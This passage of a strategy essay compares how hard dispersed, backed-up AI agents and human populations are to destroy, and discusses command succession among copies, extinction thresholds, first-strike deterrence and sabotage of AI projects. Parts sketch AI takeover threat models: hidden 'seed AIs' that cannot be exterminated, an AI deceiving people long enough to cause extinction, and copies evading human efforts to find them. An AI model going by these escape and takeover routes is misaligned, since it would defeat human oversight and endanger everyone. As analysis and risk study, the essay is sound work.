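Johnston doubts that splitting into cells makes human insurgents stronger, because cells with little contact have trouble organizing large, sophisticated attacks. Jordan answers that groups withstand the loss of a leader better if they were already decentralized, and distinguishes them from groups forced to decentralize afterward. If the same is true of software, a faction should set up its sites to operate independently before the war, and even then it should expect to defend better than it attacks.

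### Two copies that both claim command

Suppose an attack cuts off site A, where the commanding instance runs. Engineers believe the missiles destroyed the instance, so they start yesterday's backup at site B. Six hours later the link to A comes back. Two instances now have the same name, keys and memories up to yesterday, and both sincerely claim to be in command. A human army rarely has this problem, because people can easily tell a deputy from the missing general.

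Engineers usually resolve conflicts between rival commanders with numbered terms of command. Each time a quorum appoints a commander, it raises the term number by one, and every unit obeys the commander with the highest number it has seen. If the instance at A has term 7 and the one at B has term 8, any unit that has heard from B will ignore A. But units cut off along with A haven't heard from B, so they will keep obeying A.

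The quorum can close that gap by giving each commander authority for only an hour at a time. Once A has been out of contact for an hour, its orders are no longer valid anywhere. But an enemy who can jam the links for an hour can then leave whole regions without a commander.

Two instances that have been apart for a week also have different plans and may have made incompatible promises. Deleting one loses everything it learned that week. Combining their memories keeps most of that knowledge, but it doesn't settle whose promises the faction will honor. If the agent learns from experience, the two may now weigh their goals differently, which makes it less safe to assume that either would step aside.

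The keys used to sign orders can remain a single point of failure even when everything else is backed up. If a key is kept at only one site, one missile can destroy it. Copying the key to every site makes it easier to steal, and a thief could use it to give orders in the agent's name.

A better method splits the key so that any three of the five sites can sign an order together without any site ever holding the whole key. A thief then has to break into three sites. But if the faction loses three sites, it loses the key permanently, because engineers can't rebuild it from two shares. They could keep a complete spare in a vault, but then an attacker only needs to find the vault. Units also need a way to learn about new keys after a loss, and whoever controls that process can give a different commander control of the army.

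### Rules agreed in advance

A defender of the "almost impossible to destroy" view can reply that most of these conflicts come from human habits. Copies with identical goals have no personal ambitions to fight over, and they can agree on rules before the war. The rules might rank the sites in order of command, set a fallback plan for each kind of attack, and specify which copy gives way when two meet. Two isolated copies could also predict each other's actions, since each knows how the other thinks.

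Evidence on human groups gives this reply some support. Jordan told The Cipher Brief that bureaucratic organizations reorganize more easily after losing their leaders because they have clear rules of succession and standard procedures. Software can follow such rules more exactly than people, and a copy doesn't need months to learn them.

Copies that share the same rules can still act differently if they have different information. Suppose every copy is to counterattack if the capital falls. If one site hears that it has fallen and another hears that it is holding out, only the first will counterattack. The faction can avoid this by tying rules to something every site can observe, such as a clock. For example, all units could withdraw to the river if they have no contact by six in the morning. But an enemy who learns the rule can make them withdraw by jamming the radio until six.

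Agreed rules should make a succession fight between copies unlikely and reduce the harm from a short loss of contact. But an isolated copy still can't know what is happening elsewhere, so a long break in communications remains dangerous even for copies with identical goals.

### When the human principals are dead

Many AI factions would have human principals, who can't be restored from backups. If a president has to approve every missile launch in person, an attacker can disable the missiles by killing the president, however many copies of the agent survive. The faction can prevent this by naming human successors, as governments already do. But this helps little if the successors are all in the same room, and thirty of Iran's key officials died in one meeting.

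Even if some successors survive, it may be unclear whom the agent should obey. Suppose its instructions are to serve the lawful government, and after the strike a general in one city and a minister in another both claim to lead it. Copies in contact with only one claimant may recognize that one. The faction would then split even though its software worked correctly and every copy had the same goals.

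The principals could avoid a gap in command by authorizing the agent to continue the war after their deaths. This would make killing them less useful to an enemy who wanted to stop the fighting, but it would also leave the agent with instructions that nobody had the authority to change. If the principals had told it to hold a province whatever the losses, it might go on doing so even after every surviving citizen wanted peace. The principals could let it make peace on stated terms, but they would have to choose those terms before knowing how the war would go.

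A group of digital agents with no human principals has none of these problems. With any other AI faction, an attacker may do better by looking for the few people whose approval the agent needs than by looking for the agent's copies.

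## How the vulnerability of human populations compares

The people who direct an AI faction are easier to eliminate than its software, because nobody can restore a dead person from a backup. The same is true of everyone else on Earth, so digital agents might seem to have a decisive advantage in any war against humans. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Shulman, who co-wrote Forethought's essay on lock-in, covers several ways AI systems might take over the world. In one, they spread "seed AIs we can never exterminate", presumably small hidden systems that could start again after a defeat.

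People cannot be backed up or copied, and they share weaknesses an attacker could exploit. All eight billion have the same basic biology, so a single disease could in principle infect any of them. They need air within minutes, water within days and food within weeks, and nearly all their food depends on plants that grow only in a narrow range of temperatures. A digital agent needs none of these things directly. An attacker could therefore kill people with a disease or a change in the climate that left every server undamaged. A government that released such a disease would risk infecting its own citizens, but a group of digital agents with no human principals would not face that risk.

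A disease that killed most of the people who maintain the machines would soon stop the machines too, though indirectly. People don't depend on the machines to the same degree, since humans lived without computers for almost their entire history.

### How many people would have to die

Reducing humanity from eight billion people to 10,000 would mean killing all but one in every 800,000, and even that might not cause extinction. Luisa Rodriguez, in an Effective Altruism Forum essay on whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction, puts the minimum viable population at between 100 and 1,000 people. This is the smallest number with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group would have more inherited disease but wouldn't necessarily die out.

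Rodriguez considered three catastrophes and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| People killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

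Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000. A population of 10,000 would have enough genetic diversity, but bad harvests and disease outbreaks could still wipe it out.

Rodriguez's reasoning uses the same arithmetic that explains why dispersed copies of an agent are hard to destroy. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45 percent, but this assumes that a group as large as a city would almost certainly die out, which she finds implausible.

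Common causes weaken this argument, as they do the one for digital agents. Rodriguez concedes that a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, would affect every group to some degree. If only one region stayed habitable, a single disaster there could kill all the survivors. But human groups vary much more than digital instances with the same weights. Some people would be immune to a given disease, and some groups would have more farmers or cooperate better than others.

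Human survivors also face a version of the lost-state problem, because skills such as growing wheat have to be learned. Rodriguez describes the Franklin Expedition, whose more than 100 members slowly died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques of the local Inuit. She expects survivors of a modern collapse to do better. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and in her mildest case more than 50 million people could very likely feed themselves without global infrastructure. Others could learn from books while living on leftover supplies. She checked a popular survival handbook for the facts that several lost expeditions had lacked and found nearly all of them.

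She calls her work a first step and spent only an hour or two on some of the questions, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight. But the larger point, that killing almost everyone is very different from killing everyone, doesn't depend on them.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer, whose RAND paper on rogue AI considered ways to destroy every copy of a digital agent, had earlier studied whether AI could kill every human being. He wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with Lathrop and Moon. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the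 climate. They considered only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

Nuclear weapons do not appear able to kill every human. The world has about 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone or to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if an AI system aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

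Disease came closer to posing an extinction risk, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, well above the minimum for recovery. The RAND team thought deadlier attacks were possible, but an attacker would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could neither show that disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

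The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but industry can produce much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for centuries. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the authors were unsure how AI would help cause it. The scenario also provides some of the best support for the asymmetry claim, because computers can run in a sealed, cooled building on a planet where no crops grow, while a large human population can't live that way for long.

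The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. It would need the last because it would have to keep hunting survivors after society collapsed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control, though some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

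The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that nothing would limit an advanced AI system to these three methods. This is a fair criticism, since a search by three people can't rule out a method they didn't think of. But any new method would also have to reach every isolated community, so the study remains useful evidence of how hard that is. RAND's researchers also expected a capable attacker to combine methods. A disease could leave more survivors and still lead to extinction if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where they lived. A smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

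### Shulman's case for larger arsenals

Most of these reassuring findings depend on weapons that exist now. Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a full nuclear exchange between the major powers would cause extinction. In a comment on the post, Shulman (2020) agreed about existing arsenals but argued that the risk could become much higher if countries built more weapons and used several kinds together.

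Shulman estimated how many warheads the United States could build, starting from its military spending of over $700 billion a year. That was about a thirtieth of its economy, compared with a tenth at the height of the Cold War. Returning to a tenth would raise the budget to about $2.1 trillion. If half of that bought intercontinental missiles at $50 million each, the country could add about 21,000 a year. With an assumed five warheads on each missile, it would have about a million warheads after ten years. Shulman thought China could match this, and that AI and robotics might increase the numbers by orders of magnitude.

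A million warheads would change the argument that people are too spread out to target. Today's 12,000 warheads amount to one for every 12,500 square kilometers of land. A million would be one for every 150 square kilometers, an area a person can cross on foot in a few hours.

Shulman added that countries could design warheads to produce much more radiation, and that an all-out war would probably also involve biological weapons and swarms of drones, which might kill survivors in bunkers. Rodriguez's arithmetic depends on separate groups living or dying independently. Drones would weaken that independence because an enemy could use them to search for survivors hiding in different places.

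One commenter on the post thought that designing warheads for longer-lasting radiation would reduce their explosive power, and put the chance of such a change in strategy over the next seventy years at about 3 percent. The commenter also wondered whether missiles would cost much more than Shulman assumed, since weapons often get more expensive over time. In reply to a later question, Shulman put the chance of nuclear weapons alone directly causing extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1 percent. His argument is therefore strongest as a warning about future weapons in combination and gives little reason to expect extinction from a nuclear war today.

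A war on that scale would also be terrible for digital agents. A million warheads could destroy every known data center, power station and chip factory many times over. The agents would fare better than humans only if they had a complete industrial base that the weapons missed.

### How quickly each side recovers

If 10,000 survivors increased by 2 percent a year, the population would reach eight billion in about 690 years. That rate is optimistic for people without modern medicine, because the world's population has grown that fast only briefly, in the 1960s. Recovery would take nearly 1,400 years at 1 percent a year, and about 13,600 years at 0.1 percent, which is closer to the long-run rate before industry.

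A digital population with spare machines can recover from heavy losses within a day. If the catastrophe has destroyed the chip industry, though, recovery has to wait for the tens of millions of human workers that Cotra and Lee guessed today's AI systems need. Even growing at 2 percent a year, 10,000 human survivors would take about 430 years to reach 50 million. Ordinary disks would become unreadable long before then, so the human population could outlast the backups.

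The table compares what each kind of population needs in order to last indefinitely. Self-sufficient digital agents don't exist yet.

| | Human beings | Digital agents that need human workers | Self-sufficient digital agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must survive | Perhaps 1,000 people who can find one another | Weights, working machines and tens of millions of people | Weights, working machines, robots and the factories that make them |
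| What it depends on | Air, water, farmland and a tolerable climate | Everything people need, plus power and chip factories | Power, raw materials and chip factories |
| Recovery with industry intact | Decades to centuries | Minutes to months | Minutes to months |
| Recovery with industry destroyed | Centuries or longer | Only after people rebuild it | As fast as the surviving robots can rebuild it |

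### Deaths, collapsed states and extinction

Digital agents have the largest advantage over humans when an attack kills individuals, because an agent with a recent backup loses only the memories formed since then. Where good backups exist, a war is much less likely to permanently end a digital mind than a human one.

The gap is smaller when an attacker wants to defeat a state, because people surrender when resistance looks hopeless, long before an enemy has killed most of them. The Existential Risk Observatory makes this point with the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million. The Netherlands surrendered after losing roughly 0.01 percent of its population. The figure is still below 0.05 percent if it includes the Dutch soldiers killed in the preceding days.

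An AI faction can collapse with even fewer deaths, or none at all, if it loses electricity. A human government can still work without power, though badly, by using paper and messengers, while a digital agent stops as soon as its generators run out of fuel. Whether the human state or the AI faction collapses first probably depends more on fuel, communications and public support than on which side has backups. A people can also outlast the loss of its state, as the Dutch did between their government's escape to London and its return in 1945.

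Rodriguez reports that some experts think the world economy would collapse if 40 percent of people died or stopped working. She thinks at least some regions would keep essential services going even after the loss of half the population. If those experts are right, a catastrophe could stop chip production everywhere while leaving billions of people alive.

Humans are less vulnerable to extinction than digital agents as long as the agents need human workers to maintain them. Killing everyone would destroy the agents too, while people could survive the loss of every computer. If the agents become self-sufficient, humans would be more vulnerable. The agents could survive a ruined climate that killed every person, and to defeat them, humans would have to destroy or guard against every hidden copy.

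The levels also affect one another. A comment on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the extinction risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war could wreck the governments that restrain other dangers, release stocks of biological weapons and disrupt the defenses against them.

The Existential Risk Observatory sees a similar path from defeat to extinction. An AI system that had taken control of the world could kill everyone later, by any means and over any length of time. Dispersal would give people little protection by then, because the AI could take as long as it needed to search the planet. A hidden disk would be safer than a hidden village, because it needs no food and makes no noise.

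Human survival would also depend on what the victor chose to do. Redwood Research guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if AI systems seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. The largest part of that extinction risk comes from industrial expansion, which might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. Keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. A reader replied that AI systems had no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance of caring even that much. Both estimates are guesses about systems that nobody has built, and Redwood Research calls its notes low-effort.

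### What could narrow the gap

Food reserves can protect the human species very cheaply, but protecting everyone is much harder. A person who lives on grain needs about 220 kilograms a year. Feeding 1,000 people through a ten-year nuclear winter would take about 2,200 tonnes, which would cost around $660,000 at an assumed $300 a tonne. Feeding all eight billion people for ten years would take about 17.5 billion tonnes, roughly six times the world's annual cereal harvest. Rodriguez estimates that existing supplies would last billions of people for several months to a year, but might last a few hundred million for up to a decade.

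Refuges would help most if governments placed them far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty, each with enough people and supplies to restart a population, and each with an 80 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all twenty fail only about 1 percent of the time. But an enemy who knew their locations could attack them all, and the failures would then no longer be independent. A refuge is also harder to hide than a small data center. A thousand people give off about 100 kilowatts of body heat, several times as much as one server that can run an agent, and they need air and water.

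Natural refuges are less expensive. Rodriguez expects farming to remain possible after a nuclear winter in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, especially New Zealand and Australia. A commenter on Ladish's post warned that refugees might overwhelm New Zealand's food supply. New Zealanders who had survived the war would then have to choose between sharing their food and turning refugees away by force.

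Protecting people against disease would remove much of the advantage that digital agents get from not being alive. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* covers defenses that don't require a vaccine to be ready, including highly protective respirators, equipment that cleans indoor air, and networks that can detect an unfamiliar disease. It considers three kinds of disease. A refuge that closes at the first warning could escape a disease that spreads quickly. A disease that spreads widely before symptoms appear may already be inside by then, so at least one refuge should stay closed in normal times. A disease that persists in the environment and also threatens animals and plants would be hardest to wait out, because the people inside couldn't safely go back to farming.

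Settlement beyond Earth would put some people out of reach of anything that affects only this planet. But a settlement that imports spare parts and medicine from Earth would outlive it only until the supplies ran out. To last longer, it would have to make its own air, food and machinery, much as digital agents would have to make their own chips. Even a self-sufficient settlement would be vulnerable to an enemy with spacecraft, since people on Mars or the Moon would die if their shelters lost air. Digital agents could live there more easily, and once they had machines in place, they could send copies of themselves by radio.

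Whole-brain emulation could in theory give humans backups too, though it is unclear when or whether anyone will be able to scan a brain in enough detail. A stored scan would go out of date like any other backup. People disagree about whether the restored mind would be the same person. Redwood Research counts an upload as survival if the person agreed to it, or would agree on reflection, and as death otherwise. Anyone who moved entirely into software would depend on chips and electricity like any other digital agent, so a society that wanted to survive both a plague and the loss of its industry would need some members to remain biological.

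## Whether survivable copies make a first strike less likely

Two countries have more reason to fear each other when their missiles are easy to destroy than when they are hidden, because each could disarm the other by striking first. Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that American bombers at known bases invited such an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling applied the point to both sides, comparing them to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, each holding a gun. Neither wants to shoot, but either might, because he suspects the other is about to. That reason to shoot disappears if shooting first can't stop the other from shooting back. Schelling concluded that each side should want the other's missiles, as well as its own, to be safe from attack.

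Dispersed copies of a digital agent might keep the peace in the same way, and a small model helps to work out when. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* from a successful first strike. Retaliation by all the victim's forces would cost the attacker *D*, but the strike destroys a share *q* of the victim's means of retaliation, so the attacker pays only *D*(1 − *q*). The strike is worthwhile if *G* is greater than *D*(1 − *q*), or in other words if *q* is greater than 1 − *G*/*D*. With *G* = 10 and *D* = 100, the attacker has to destroy more than 90 percent. (These numbers and those in the later examples are invented.)

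In the model, half the weapons do half the damage, which understates the danger of nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of a force but the rest could still do 60 percent of the full force's damage, the attacker would suffer that 60 percent rather than the 5 percent predicted by the model.

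It also assumes that a state that holds back will not be attacked. In a crisis, a state may expect the opponent to strike, which would mean a loss of 100. If *q* is 0.8, striking first brings a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 20, for a net loss of 10. Waiting is worse if the chance of an enemy strike is above 10 percent. If *q* is 0.5, striking first has a net loss of 40, so the chance must be above 40 percent. When the opponent's forces are safer, a state must therefore think an attack more likely before striking first seems sensible.

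The political scientist James Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear is more dangerous than a planned surprise attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a state confident that it could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the attack. Even if an attacker calculates the *q* it needs, it can only guess whether it would achieve it.

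### A surviving commander needs surviving weapons

Backups lower *q* only if they restore the power to retaliate in time, because a digital agent that survives without weapons can't punish an attacker. Suppose a share *s* of the faction's weapons survives a strike, and there is a chance *r* that someone with authority orders them fired before the attacker finds them. On average, the faction retaliates with a share *s* × *r* of its weapons. The table shows three cases, with *G* = 10 and *D* = 100 as before.

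| Weapons that survive | Chance of an order in time | Share that retaliates | Cost to the attacker | Does the strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 3 | Yes |
| 30% | 90% | 27% | 27 | No |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 5 | Yes |

In the first two cases, the faction has the same surviving weapons, and whether it deters an attack depends on having replicas that can order retaliation. In the third, command is perfect, but the attacker still gains by striking. The share of weapons used to retaliate cannot exceed the share that survives, so another thousand backup disks would not protect a faction that would lose 95 percent of its launchers.

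If a command system restarts slowly, weapons that survived the first strike can be destroyed before they are used. Winter-Levy suggested that a cyberattack on an enemy's command network might only delay retaliation, but could still give the attacker time to track down submarines and mobile launchers. Suppose a fifth of a faction's launchers survive the first wave, and the attacker then destroys a fifth of the remainder every hour. If a replica gives the order at once, retaliation does 20 units of damage to the attacker, which is more than it gains from the strike. If a backup takes four hours to start, only about 8 percent of the original launchers are left, and the attacker comes out ahead.

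Human governments have found cheaper ways than copying to keep their forces able to retaliate after their leaders die. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The captain opens it if he judges that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its sensors indicated that an attack had destroyed the national command. Copies of an agent add least to a side that already has such arrangements. A replica could still do some things that a letter can't, such as checking whether the attack was real or stopping when the enemy offers terms, but a rule requiring a quorum might prevent it from firing at all.

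An agent that is good at breaking into computers has less need for surviving weapons, since it could retaliate from any server with a network connection. But Fearon expects cyberattacks to do temporary damage to military command systems, and probably to weapons too. The threat of a few weeks' disruption would deter far fewer attacks than the threat of losing a city.

Copies can also deter by denial, which in the model lowers *G* instead of *q*. If an attacker mainly hopes to paralyze the faction's command and replicas take over within a second, the gain might fall from 10 to 4. The attacker would then have to destroy more than 96 percent of the means of retaliation, instead of 90 percent.

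### Striking before the copies spread

Preparing to survive an attack can provoke one. Suppose an attack today would destroy 95 percent of a faction's means of retaliation, but the faction has begun a dispersal program that will cut the figure to 50 percent. By attacking now, the opponent would gain 10 and lose 5. After dispersal, it would lose 50 from the same attack. Without the program, the opponent could put off the decision and hope the dispute went away, but now it has to decide before the dispersal is finished.

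The opponent might strike even if it would lose by attacking today. Suppose *q* is only 0.85, so striking has a net loss of 5. If the opponent expects that a dispersed faction would later coerce it into giving up something worth 20, it is better off striking now and losing 5.

Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two sides in this position might fail to reach a bargain. Suppose they dispute a province that will yield 10 a year for ten years. The weakening side has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. The weakening side can therefore expect 55 from a war, and the rising side 15. A permanent split that gave the weakening side 60 and the rising side 40 would leave both better off. But in a year the weakening side's chance of winning will have dropped to 30 percent, and the province will have 90 left to yield, so it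 could then expect only 12 from a war. The rising side would have little reason to leave it more than that. Even if the weakening side takes the whole of the first year's yield, waiting brings it about 22. It fights now because the rising side can't bind itself to honor the split later.

A faction that is dispersing its forces is in the same position as a rising power. It can promise never to exploit its new safety, but nobody can enforce that promise once it has dispersed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find the same problem in the race to build advanced AI. If rivals think the winner could dominate everyone else, they have a reason to go to war before anyone wins, especially if the leader can't credibly commit to restraint.

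History suggests that leaders are tempted to strike first but rarely do so against an enemy that can hit back. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had any nuclear weapons. By contrast, the United States never attacked Soviet submarines, although Winter-Levy said the US Navy was good at tracking them for a time between the 1960s and the 1980s, while they were still noisy. But the United States could never find every submarine at once, so the model also predicts no attack, and the case can't show what a government would do with a *q* of 0.95.

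The slowest part of the dispersal program determines how long the dangerous period lasts. A faction can copy its weights to other countries within days, but the servers to run them and the launchers to retaliate take months or years to build. An opponent that notices the first copies leaving may become alarmed long before the faction is any safer. The faction could disperse in secret, but forces can't deter an attacker that doesn't know about them. The best sequence is probably to disperse quietly, then reveal roughly how many armed sites exist but not where they are.

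Dispersal may also make the faction bolder. Suppose a side that stands firm in a crisis gains 10 if the opponent backs down and loses 100 if war follows. It should stand firm only if the chance of war is below about 9 percent. If dispersal reduces its loss in a war to 20, it can accept a chance of up to 33 percent. Fearon compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which the sides bid by running risks, so a side with less to lose can bid higher. He uses North Korea to show how far a secure arsenal can free a weak state to defy stronger ones, since the American advantage in weapons has not given Washington any noticeable ability to stop the North's nuclear program. But the risk a side will run also depends on how much it values what is at stake. How much safer dispersal would make an AI faction feel depends on what it fears losing, which may include far more than its own copies.

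### Which sides face each other

The table gives each side's net result from striking first, again with *G* = 10 and *D* = 100. An attack is assumed to destroy half of a dispersed faction's means of retaliation and 95 percent of a concentrated one's. In the last row, the AI faction has many copies but few protected launchers (*q* = 0.93), while the human-run state has submarines at sea (*q* = 0.4).

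| Pairing | If the first side strikes | If the second side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed AI faction and dispersed AI faction | −40 | −40 |
| Dispersed AI faction and concentrated AI faction | +5 | −40 |
| AI faction with many copies and human-run state with submarines | −50 | +3 |

Two dispersed factions have little to gain from a surprise attack. Their main danger is a flaw that all of one side's replicas share. If the other side discovers it, *q* could jump from 0.5 to nearly 1 overnight, then drop back as soon as someone installs a software update. The discoverer would have only days or hours to exploit the flaw, and no time to negotiate.

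Of the three pairings, a dispersed faction facing a concentrated one seems the most likely to end in a first strike. The dispersed faction can gain by striking first, and the concentrated faction knows it. If the concentrated faction starts dispersing too, its opponent has a reason to attack before the dispersal is finished. The concentrated faction could instead order its forces to fire at the first warning of an attack. This protects its ability to retaliate without moving anything, but a false alarm could then start the war.

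In the last pairing, the agent would almost certainly survive a strike, but its faction's exposed launchers make one more likely. The human-run state has a mortal leader and no backups, but its submarines can retaliate under orders written in advance. If the two sides swapped weapons, the results would be reversed. The difference between software and people matters more for the speed of command. A faction that restores its command in a second can exploit the hours a human government spends working out who is in charge, so the state would need standing orders more than the faction would.

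### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that states deliberately keep some of their most valuable assets vulnerable. It argues that if a state tried to build AI that could dominate a rival great power, the rival would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

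Under MAIM, states watch one another's projects through spying or inspections. If one approaches a dangerous point, its rivals begin with covert sabotage and escalate, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centers. The most important danger point is what the three writers call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A state that expects sabotage should decide not to start. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM relies on preemption, with rivals acting before the project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack.

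The proposal is modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, so that each remained exposed to the other's missiles. Cold War stability required that weapons be protected from attack and that cities remain exposed. A data center that trains advanced AI is hard to classify as one or the other, because it is both a valuable asset that a rival can threaten and a possible source of new weapons. A rival may see a bid for dominance even if the owner hardens or disperses the data center purely for defense.

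Dispersal interferes with MAIM much less during training than afterward. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the huge sites used for training produce too much heat to hide easily underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Once training is finished, the developer can put the weights on a thousand disks within a day. Sabotage can then destroy the machines that run the model but probably not every copy of the weights. Rivals who want to stop the project for good therefore have to act before training ends, the same kind of deadline that a dispersal program would create. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

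Even during training, backups limit the damage from sabotage. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that developers who discover sabotage can go back to the last good saved version. In a 300-day training run, a developer that catches the corruption after ten days loses about 3 percent of its time. Destroying hardware through software is also difficult. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. He has also taken part in war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and has yet to see sabotage stop development completely. His argument about saved versions doesn't rely on these games, whose results depend on the players' assumptions.

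Delay may not be enough to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. A project that costs 5 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded is worth trying unless sabotage works more than 95 percent of the time. A few spare clusters elsewhere could easily keep the success rate of sabotage below that. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to threaten targets outside the AI project, which would make it deterrence by punishment and much more likely to escalate.

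In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states would carry out the threat. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they argue that a Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They add that developers can rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites, so an attacker would be risking nuclear war for an uncertain result.

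Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. They argue that a state that hardens its data centers against sabotage has less to spend on research, and that if it also rejects inspections, it reveals hostile aims to its rivals. The point about spending is convincing, but the point about hostile aims is weaker, because companies also spread their computing across sites to find electricity or guard against fires, and a rival could mistake ordinary caution for a bid for dominance.

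*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a sabotage regime can be stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to disrupt them. Dispersal reduces both. Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis calls the second argument circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it.

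The disagreement about dispersal has led to two proposed fixes. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that states could agree to keep their AI computing centralized and unhardened even after technology allows them to spread it out. Abecassis would set the limits earlier, on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. His version would probably withstand dispersal better, because the few factories that make the chips would be much harder for a developer to scatter than its data centers. It would also delay many of the benefits of AI.

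Copying a model's weights weakens a rival's motive for sabotage by giving its spies more chances to steal them. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it tried. A rival that has the same model has less reason to bomb the data center that made it. But theft narrows the gap between the rivals only if the thief has enough chips to run the model.

### Resilience as an alternative

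By 2026, some strategists were recommending resilience instead of deliberate vulnerability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry and proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

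Redundancy, including copies in allied countries, makes an attack look futile without requiring anyone to believe a threat. Mueller's chapter in the 2025 collection describes the drawbacks. A state has to pay for redundancy in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever the state left unprotected. If a state duplicates its data centers but depends on one chip factory, the attacker can target the factory instead.

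Whether resilience would calm a rival depends on what the rival thinks AI can do. If AI mainly offers economic growth and better conventional weapons, a resilient AI industry resembles a hidden missile force, since it removes the reward for attacking and threatens nobody's survival. If AI could soon destroy a rival's ability to retaliate, resilience removes the rival's chance to prevent that by sabotage, and war may look like the only option left. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear the second case. Fearon thinks that case is unlikely, because a threatened state has many cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, disconnected computers and bombs smuggled into place. His reasons seem good for the next few years but harder to judge for systems far more advanced than today's. Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, so even a mistaken fear could lead to an attack.

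### When both sides spend more

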